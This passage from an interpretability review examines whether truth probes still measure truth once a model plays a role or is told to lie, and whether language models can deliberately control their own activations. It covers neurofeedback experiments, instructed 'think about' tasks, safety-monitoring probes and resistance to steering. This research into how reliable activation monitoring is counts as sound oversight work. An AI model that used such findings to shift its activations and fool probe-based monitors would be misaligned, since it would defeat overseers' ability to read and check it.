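These results suggest that a probe trained on short prompts could label false claims as factual in a long conversation, on the same topic the model is getting wrong. Checking the probe on general facts during that conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it still works on those. Steering can fail in the same way. One direction made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty context, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. Its effect on the consciousness questions stayed the same.

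### Did the concept change, or did the probe stop measuring it?

A reversed margin may mean that the model now represents the false claims as factual. Alternatively, the model may represent their truth as before, while the probe responds to something else that used to coincide with truth.

The second reading is easy to make precise. Let t be 1 for a factual answer and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 for the answer that fits the model's current role and −1 for the other. Suppose that the activation is

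x = tu + aw,

where u and w are at right angles, u has length 1 and w has length 2. In an empty context, the factual answer also fits the role, so a probe trained there learns the direction u + w and gives the factual answer a score of 1 + 4 = 5. In a role that calls for false answers, the factual answer has a = −1 and scores 1 − 4 = −3. The margin reverses although the truth component, tu, is exactly the same.

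Training on opposite-day prompts should solve this problem, because *a* no longer matches *t* and the probe has to rely on *u*. The margins still reversed in the longer conversations, which counts against the simplest version of the second reading. But a probe that ignores whatever opposite-day prompts reverse may still respond to something that reverses only during a sustained role.

Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to roles. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in science reasoning, biology and a test of common misconceptions. In five models, the cosine between any two of these directions was at most 0.31. A change of subject may therefore weaken a probe, but it can't explain Lampinen and colleagues' reversals, because the topic questions had positive margins before the conversations began.

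*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared the curves for various features in an instruction-trained model with those in its base model. When the instruction-trained model read text that it hadn't written, the curves pointed in roughly the same directions as in the base model, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all features but one. When it generated its own text, the curves kept much the same shape, but the cosines were between −0.06 and −0.38. A probe trained in one of these conditions could therefore fail in the other, even if the structure it was meant to detect is intact.

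One test is to train a new probe in the changed context and compare its direction with the old one's. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion*, using prompts that told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie. In both conditions, a linear classifier could separate true from false statements. The classifier directions for the two conditions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers, at right angles in the middle layers and almost opposite in the later ones. The same happened when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

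Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the factuality direction. The formula above gives the same result without rotating anything, if a now stands for the answer the model is about to give. The difference between true and false statements points along u + w in the honest condition and along u − w in the lying one, and the cosine between these is

(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖w‖²).

With u of length 1, the cosine is 1 when w is zero, 0 when w has length 1, and −0.8 when w has length 3. A model that prepares its answer more strongly from layer to layer would produce this sequence. Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This changed both the answer and the angle, and they conclude only that the two have a common cause.

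The study can't separate truth from the planned answer because it kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction. In the lying condition, every true statement led to the answer "false", so a new probe trained in that condition could achieve perfect accuracy by reading the planned answer and reversing it. Including trials in which the model ignored the instruction to lie would weaken the link between truth and the answer.

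To separate the two readings, an experiment has to vary whether a claim is true independently of whether the model's character accepts it, within one conversation. The model could play a character who accepts some true and some false claims about chakras and rejects others of both kinds. Researchers would train one probe for truth and one for the character's opinion, then test both on new claims and in short prompts.

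If a single direction separated true from false claims in both the conversation and short prompts, whatever the character believed, the representation of truth would not have moved, and the old probe would have been measuring a mixture of truth and something else. If truth could be decoded in the conversation only along a new direction, the representation would have moved. If only the character's opinion could be decoded, the model would no longer represent the truth of those claims linearly at that layer and token.

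Even with the last outcome, the model could still compute the information again at a later token, as it may have done when it criticized its earlier answers. Researchers could test whether the model uses the truth direction by changing the activation only along that direction, then asking the model to step out of character and correct any mistakes.

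## Whether a model can change its own activations on purpose

A prompt or a role that the model plays can change its activations. A separate question is whether a model can change them because it was asked to, or because doing so would earn it a better score. If it can, a probe's score depends partly on what the model is trying to do.

### What counts as control

Suppose a researcher asks a model to raise the score of a sentiment probe, and the model writes "What a lovely morning". The score goes up, but only because the sentence is cheerful, and it would also have gone up if the model had been given that sentence to read. In the strict sense, a model controls its activations only if a readout (a number computed from the activations by a fixed rule) moves in the instructed direction and the choice of text doesn't explain the movement.

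A model could change its activations on purpose even while writing the same sentence every time. But any earlier text can shift the activations for a sentence, so a shift after an instruction is only weak evidence of control. The evidence is stronger if the shift also reverses when the instruction is reversed.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, distinguish three reasons why a readout might change as instructed. The model may infer from the conversation which sentences score well and write those. It may choose its sentences by consulting its own activations. Or it may process a given sentence differently, whoever wrote it. They count the last two as control, although only the third meets the strict definition.

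A model that could consult its own activations would have privileged access to them, which means a way of knowing its own states that others lack. People can tell that they are hungry without observing themselves, for example, while others have to go by what they say and do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) defines a strict version for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity in a form it can use, and an observer who sees only its input and output texts can't reliably recover it. The observer doesn't have the model's weights, because anyone with the weights could compute every activation.

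They illustrate the definition with temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. Song and colleagues then found that, whatever the real setting, the model generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after a request for a factual one. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well, so the first model had no privileged access to it.

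### Holding a word in mind while copying a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, he told them not to think about the word. He then measured the cosine similarity between the models' activations on the sentence and a vector representing the word.

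The cosine was higher with "think" than with "don't think" in all nine models. In most of them, it stayed above the level for unrelated words even with "don't think". A conditional reward, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", worked about as well as an instruction.

The gap depends mostly on the instruction rather than on whether the prompt affirms or negates the word "aquariums". Lindsey tested this with pairs of statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", followed by the same request to copy a sentence, and the gap became much smaller or disappeared. The test was needed because attention could carry information about aquariums from the prompt into the copied sentence without the model controlling its activations. Both versions of the prompt contain the word, so its presence alone doesn't explain the gap, but the difference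 between affirming and negating it might.

The model might also be preparing to write about aquariums until the instruction to copy the sentence overrides this at the end. This is harder to rule out because Lindsey's vectors come from a context in which the model is about to talk about the word. He accepts that the task probably uses much the same mechanisms as talking about the word, although the prompt tells the model to write only the sentence. The signal fell to baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models. The newer models may therefore represent the word without any tendency to say it, but the signal would also fall if they planned to say the word and late layers canceled the plan.

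Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They added a baseline prompt that asks only for the sentence and doesn't mention the concept. Their readout is the projection of an activation onto the concept's direction, which equals the activation's length times its cosine with that direction. They score an instruction by

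d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean at baseline) / standard deviation at baseline,

where the standard deviation is taken across sentences. If the projection averages 10 at baseline with a standard deviation of 2, and 22 after "Think about bread while you write", d′ is 6. The table shows five of the models. Its third column gives the rank correlation between the projection and an instructed intensity from 1 to 4, and its last column tests whether a model can confine the concept to a layer named in the prompt.

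| Model | Rise with "think" (d′) | Fall below baseline with "do not think" (d′) | Intensity in the right order | Confined to one layer (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The "think" instruction raised the projection in every model. "Do not think" usually brought it back to about its level when the prompt never mentions the concept, and seldom much lower. Small positive values in the first two columns are weak evidence of an effect, because Kowalski and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect, which favors positive scores even if the instruction does nothing.

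A projection near baseline also doesn't show that the concept is absent. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, activations under "do not think" still pointed toward the concept more than at baseline, but they were shorter, which can bring the projection back to baseline even when the direction hasn't returned. For example, a hypothetical activation with a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.10 has a projection of 10, and so does one with a length of 80 and a cosine of 0.125.

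The baseline prompt doesn't name the concept, so comparing it with the "think" prompt can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of mentioning the concept. The intensity test does this better because "Think at intensity 1 out of 4 about bread" and "Think at intensity 4 out of 4 about bread" both name bread once and differ only in one digit. In most models the projection rose with the requested intensity, so their activations must depend on what the instruction means and not only on which concept it names.

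This control is coarse. When asked, models could concentrate the concept near the end of the sentence, but they did so less reliably at the beginning or in the middle, and no model could confine it to a chosen layer. The concept appeared most strongly on punctuation and on words such as "the", perhaps because copying these leaves more room in the activation for other information.

Copying a sentence is also very easy, so Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials, at five levels of difficulty, while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96 to 11 percent as the problems got harder, but was the same whether or not it was told to think about the concept. That concept stayed more prominent in its activations than 29 others, although for the hardest problems the uncertainty range for the difference included zero.

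As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, nobody trained these models to control their activations. The developers of two OLMo models publish intermediate versions, which show how control changed during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall control score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 at the end, and to 0.40–0.42 after further training. But larger models didn't score higher, and within most families newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may exert control through subtler representations that simple projections miss.

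They mean the representations described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. According to Anthropic, these are smaller in magnitude than a model's other representations but still affect its performance on some tasks. Baldelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researchers asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and its activations represented the correct number.

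Here the prompt doesn't contain the number, so attention can't copy it from the instruction. But a model may count characters without being asked, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it breaks lines at a fixed width. So the evidence for control is how much more clearly the count appears with the instruction than without it.

None of these tasks requires privileged access, because the prompt specifies the word or what to count, and the model can comply without any information about its own activations. Lindsey says that this kind of control may not involve introspection. It is closer to ordinary instruction following, except that the model carries out the instruction in its activations rather than in its text.

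### Learning from labeled examples

In neurofeedback experiments on people, a scanner or electrodes measure brain activity, and a computer turns the measurement into a score, shown for example as a circle that grows as the score rises. Participants try to change the score, often without knowing what it represents. People have learned to regulate even the activity of a single neuron this way.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families can change their own activations on purpose. They used sentences describing moral or immoral behavior. For each test, they chose a direction in activation space, either that of a probe for morality or a principal component of the activations. They projected each sentence's average activation onto this direction and labeled the sentence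 1 or 0 depending on the result. The prompt then listed up to 256 labeled sentences and asked the model to imitate one of the two labels.

In the explicit task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit task, the researchers put a randomly chosen sentence in the model's reply, so the model could not choose the words. They measured success by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two labels' average projections divided by the typical standard deviation of projections within a label. For example, averages of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 give a d of 1.

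In the explicit task, the projections moved toward the requested label. The effect was largest for the morality direction, and larger for leading principal components than for components such as the 512th. In Llama 3.1 70B, the morality readouts for some sentences went beyond their usual range. The implicit task had a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller, and near zero in early layers. Li and colleagues conclude that models can control a space of far fewer dimensions than their activations have, and use the phrase "limited degree of metacognition" in the published abstract.

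The control was also imprecise. Prompts that targeted one of the leading components usually moved that component less than prompts that targeted other directions did. A model that could find the labeled direction among its own activations should have moved it more when the labels were for that direction.

Aoki and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the task doesn't require privileged access. If "Helping others in need is a kind act" has the label 1 and a sentence defending harm to innocent people has the label 0, any reader can guess what the labels mean. The model can then write another kind sentence, as an outside observer could, and its activations will move as requested because the sentence is kind.

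The implicit task holds the reply constant, but a version of the problem remains. After reading the examples, the model may plan to write something kind, and that plan may still be present in its activations when the researchers substitute another sentence. Lindsey makes the same criticism and admits that it also applies to his own experiment. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method reveals abilities beyond ordinary in-context learning. They see its advantage as letting a researcher choose exactly which direction the model has to report or control.

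### One sentence and fifty scores

Aoki and colleagues removed the examples to eliminate the clue. They told the model to maximize a score while replying only with one fixed sentence. After each reply, they applied a probe to the sentence's average activation at one layer and gave the model the result as a whole number from 0 to 100. They repeated this for 50 turns without telling the model what the score measured.

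They ran the procedure on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, at five depths in each, with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. Each of the three data sets had about 250 sentences. In one condition, the score rose with the probe's output, so a probability of 0.70 for "positive" gave a score of 70. A second condition reversed the scale, so the same sentence scored 30. A third used random scores.

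The sentiment probe's output at the middle layer rose over the conversation in all three conditions, so the rise must have had a cause other than successful control, such as the growing length of the conversation. Without the reversed and random scores, it would have looked like the model was controlling its activations.

The better test is whether the output was higher when high outputs earned high scores than when low outputs did. Aoki and colleagues made this comparison for the probe and for the model's own judgment of the sentence, which they asked for outside the feedback loop. Of the 120 tests, 45 were significant in the expected direction after correction for multiple testing: 24 for sentiment, 13 for moral acceptability and 8 for truth. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 tests and Qwen3-32B in only 6. All the effects were small, with Cohen's d below 0.5.

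Forty-five significant results are too many to dismiss as chance, but they don't necessarily show control. The sentiment output drifted upward anyway, so scores would have tended to rise in the ordinary condition and fall in the reversed one. A conversation full of high scores resembles praise and might make the activations more positive, even if the model learned nothing about what the score measured. That would also explain why sentiment gave the most significant results.

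The negative results are limited too. Aoki and colleagues point out that success on this task would be evidence of privileged control, but failure doesn't rule it out. A larger or differently trained model might succeed. The drift shows that the activations have room to vary even when the sentence is fixed.

### When another model writes the sentences

Aoki and colleagues showed that the text could explain the earlier results, but not that it did. Baldelli and colleagues tested this directly by separating the model that writes the sentences (the writer) from the model whose activations determine the score (the subject). If a model has useful access to its own activations, it should raise its own score more than an equally skilled outside writer could.

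They used 42 readouts, most of which are hard to guess from the text. Six were probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Twelve measured how sharply the path of activations turns or changes from token to token. The others were projections onto principal components or onto directions that a separate text encoder couldn't reconstruct from the sentence. They scaled each readout so that the median of a reference set of ordinary sentences was 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart.

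Readouts drift as a conversation gets longer, and the words "as high as possible" may themselves affect them. Baldelli and colleagues therefore paired each session with a control session that had the same instruction but random scores. Suppose that one readout ends a conversation with these made-up values:

| Instruction | With real scores | With random scores | Effect of real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
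| Maximize | 58 | 55 | +3 |
| Minimize | 54 | 53 | +1 |

With real scores, the readout ends 4 points higher under "maximize" than under "minimize". Random scores, which carry no useful feedback, also produce a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the random-score control sessions leaves an effect of +3 for "maximize" and +1 for "minimize". Real scores therefore raise the readout by 2 points on average whatever the goal, perhaps because they vary less from turn to turn than random ones. Subtracting the "minimize" effect from the "maximize" effect removes this shared increase and gives 3 − 1 = 2. Relative to the shared increase, the model has moved the readout about one point in each direction in response to its goal.

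This measure captures only what a model gains from the feedback. If a prompt named the readout and the model raised it immediately, the model would also raise it when given random scores, so the subtraction would remove the effect. The results below therefore don't conflict with the much larger effects that Kowalski and colleagues found for named concepts.

In the first experiment, five models each wrote sentences for themselves and for the other four, over 20 turns. Gemma 4 31B moved its own readouts by 24 points in the instructed direction, relative to random scores, and Qwen3.5 27B moved its own by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. In one session, the opening sentence was about subcontractors and scored 61. Qwen followed it with a sentence about an ancient library, which scored 78, and another about a mysterious artifact, which scored 21.

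But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts. To compare the cases fairly, Baldelli and colleagues modeled the effect of writer W on subject S as

effect ≈ m + a_W + b_S,

where m is an average, a_W is the writer's skill and b_S is how easily the subject's readouts move. They fitted these numbers to the 20 pairs in which writer and subject differ, then predicted how well each model should do on itself. For example, an average of 5, a skill of 6 and a susceptibility of 1 predict an effect of 12. An actual effect well above 12 would suggest that the model gained something from access to its own activations. None of the five models did significantly better than predicted.

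Most of the effect can't have come from the subject changing how it processed the sentences regardless of who wrote them, because the readouts of Gemma and Qwen didn't change when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences. The successful writers must have learned, at least in part, which kinds of sentence scored well. They could do this even with readouts that nobody would guess from the text.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model generated no text itself. They tested ten models with 40 sentences each. For seven models, the difference in readout between maximizing and minimizing stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The other three moved their readouts as instructed. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6 27B at 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B at only 0.4. Each difference combines both directions,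 so Gemma's effect in one direction is about 0.2 points, compared with 24 when it could choose its words.

The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns and persisted. It came mostly from readouts two thirds of the way through the network, and telling these models how the score worked made no difference. Gemma's effect appeared only near the end of the conversation, and only when the prompt explained the score. When the researchers repeated the test with six probes of the kind used to monitor models for safety, they found little sustained control, and on average no model lowered its scores as instructed.

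The only remaining explanation of the three is that the model changes how it processes the sentence. The activations on the repeated sentence vary slightly from turn to turn, and the model can attend to both those earlier activations and the scores that followed them. It might learn from these pairs which variations score well, much as transformers trained on regression problems learn a rule from examples in a prompt.

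The effect could also arise because the model reacts differently to success and failure. Rising scores mean success under one instruction and failure under the other, so this difference could move some readouts in the instructed direction even if the model has no information about what they measure. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores may have different effects under the two instructions. Averaging over 42 unrelated readouts makes such a coincidence less likely, but blocking attention to earlier activations while leaving the scores visible would be a better test.

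### Recovering from steering

A model might also counteract a change that someone else makes to its activations. Baldelli and colleagues cite *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can notice steering and recover from it. But a model's output can recover without the model controlling its activations. Lindsey points out that a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognize the obsession by reading the first few sentences it has written. It could then change the subject while the steering vector still displaces its activations. Researchers would have to measure whether the activations return toward their unsteered values, and whether they do so before the model could detect the steering from its own text.

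### Inside and outside the manifold

Li and colleagues compare their results with those of Sadtler and colleagues' *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), in which monkeys controlled a signal through the activity of recorded neurons. Neurons tend to vary together, so their joint activity stays near a low-dimensional set called the intrinsic manifold. When the researchers changed how activity determined the signal, the monkeys learned the new mapping more easily if it relied on patterns within the manifold than if it required patterns outside it.

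Suppose two neurons always fire equally, so that their activity is (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3), and the signal is the sum of the two numbers. If the new signal is 8 minus the sum, the monkey can still produce low and high values with the same three patterns and only has to learn which pattern gives which value. If the new signal is the first number minus the second, all three patterns give 0, and any other value requires a new pattern, such as (3, 1).

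Li and colleagues found that models have more control over leading principal components than later ones, which resembles this result but doesn't test the same difference. Ordinary activations vary along the 512th component too, though less, so a model could shift its activations along that component without leaving the manifold. Variance also doesn't reliably show which points are on a curved manifold. For example, the empty center of the weekday ring is off the manifold, even though it lies in the plane of the ring's two leading components.

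Baldelli and colleagues come closest to Sadtler's test with 12 readouts that project activations onto random directions among components 20 to 200, 200 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 3,000. If models could control only the main directions of their activations, the effect should shrink from the first range to the last. But each range has only four directions, two at each of two depths, and ordinary activations still vary along all of them.

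The scale also makes scores hard to compare. If ordinary sentences span 10 units along one direction and 0.1 along another, one point on the score is 0.1 units in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so equal scores could reflect a hundredfold difference in how far the activations moved. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare two readouts that need movements of similar size, one that gives new scores to familiar activations and one that changes only when the activations leave their usual region.

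A similar result in a language model might also have a different cause. Li and colleagues note that neurofeedback in animals and people usually takes hours or days, during which connections between neurons can change. That process is more like training than prompting. In the language-model experiments, the weights stayed fixed, so the model could learn only from its context.

These experiments show movement within a model's geometry, not a change to it, because text only selects among activations that the model could already produce. A model can change the map from texts to activations by writing its own training data, but no score or instruction in these studies changed it. Lindsey and Kowalski and colleagues also measured movement along directions they had taken from ordinary prompts about the same words, so the instruction strengthened an existing feature in an unusual place. Some activations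 may have gone beyond their usual range, as in Llama 3.1 70B, but moving farther along a direction doesn't rearrange the concepts.

A more specific test could use the weekdays. Researchers could ask a model to copy the same sentence while thinking about Monday, then Tuesday and so on, and average the activations for each day. If the averages formed the ring of weekdays in calendar order, the instruction would have moved the activations between points on an existing feature manifold. If they formed seven unrelated clusters, the model could represent each word on instruction without preserving the relations between them.
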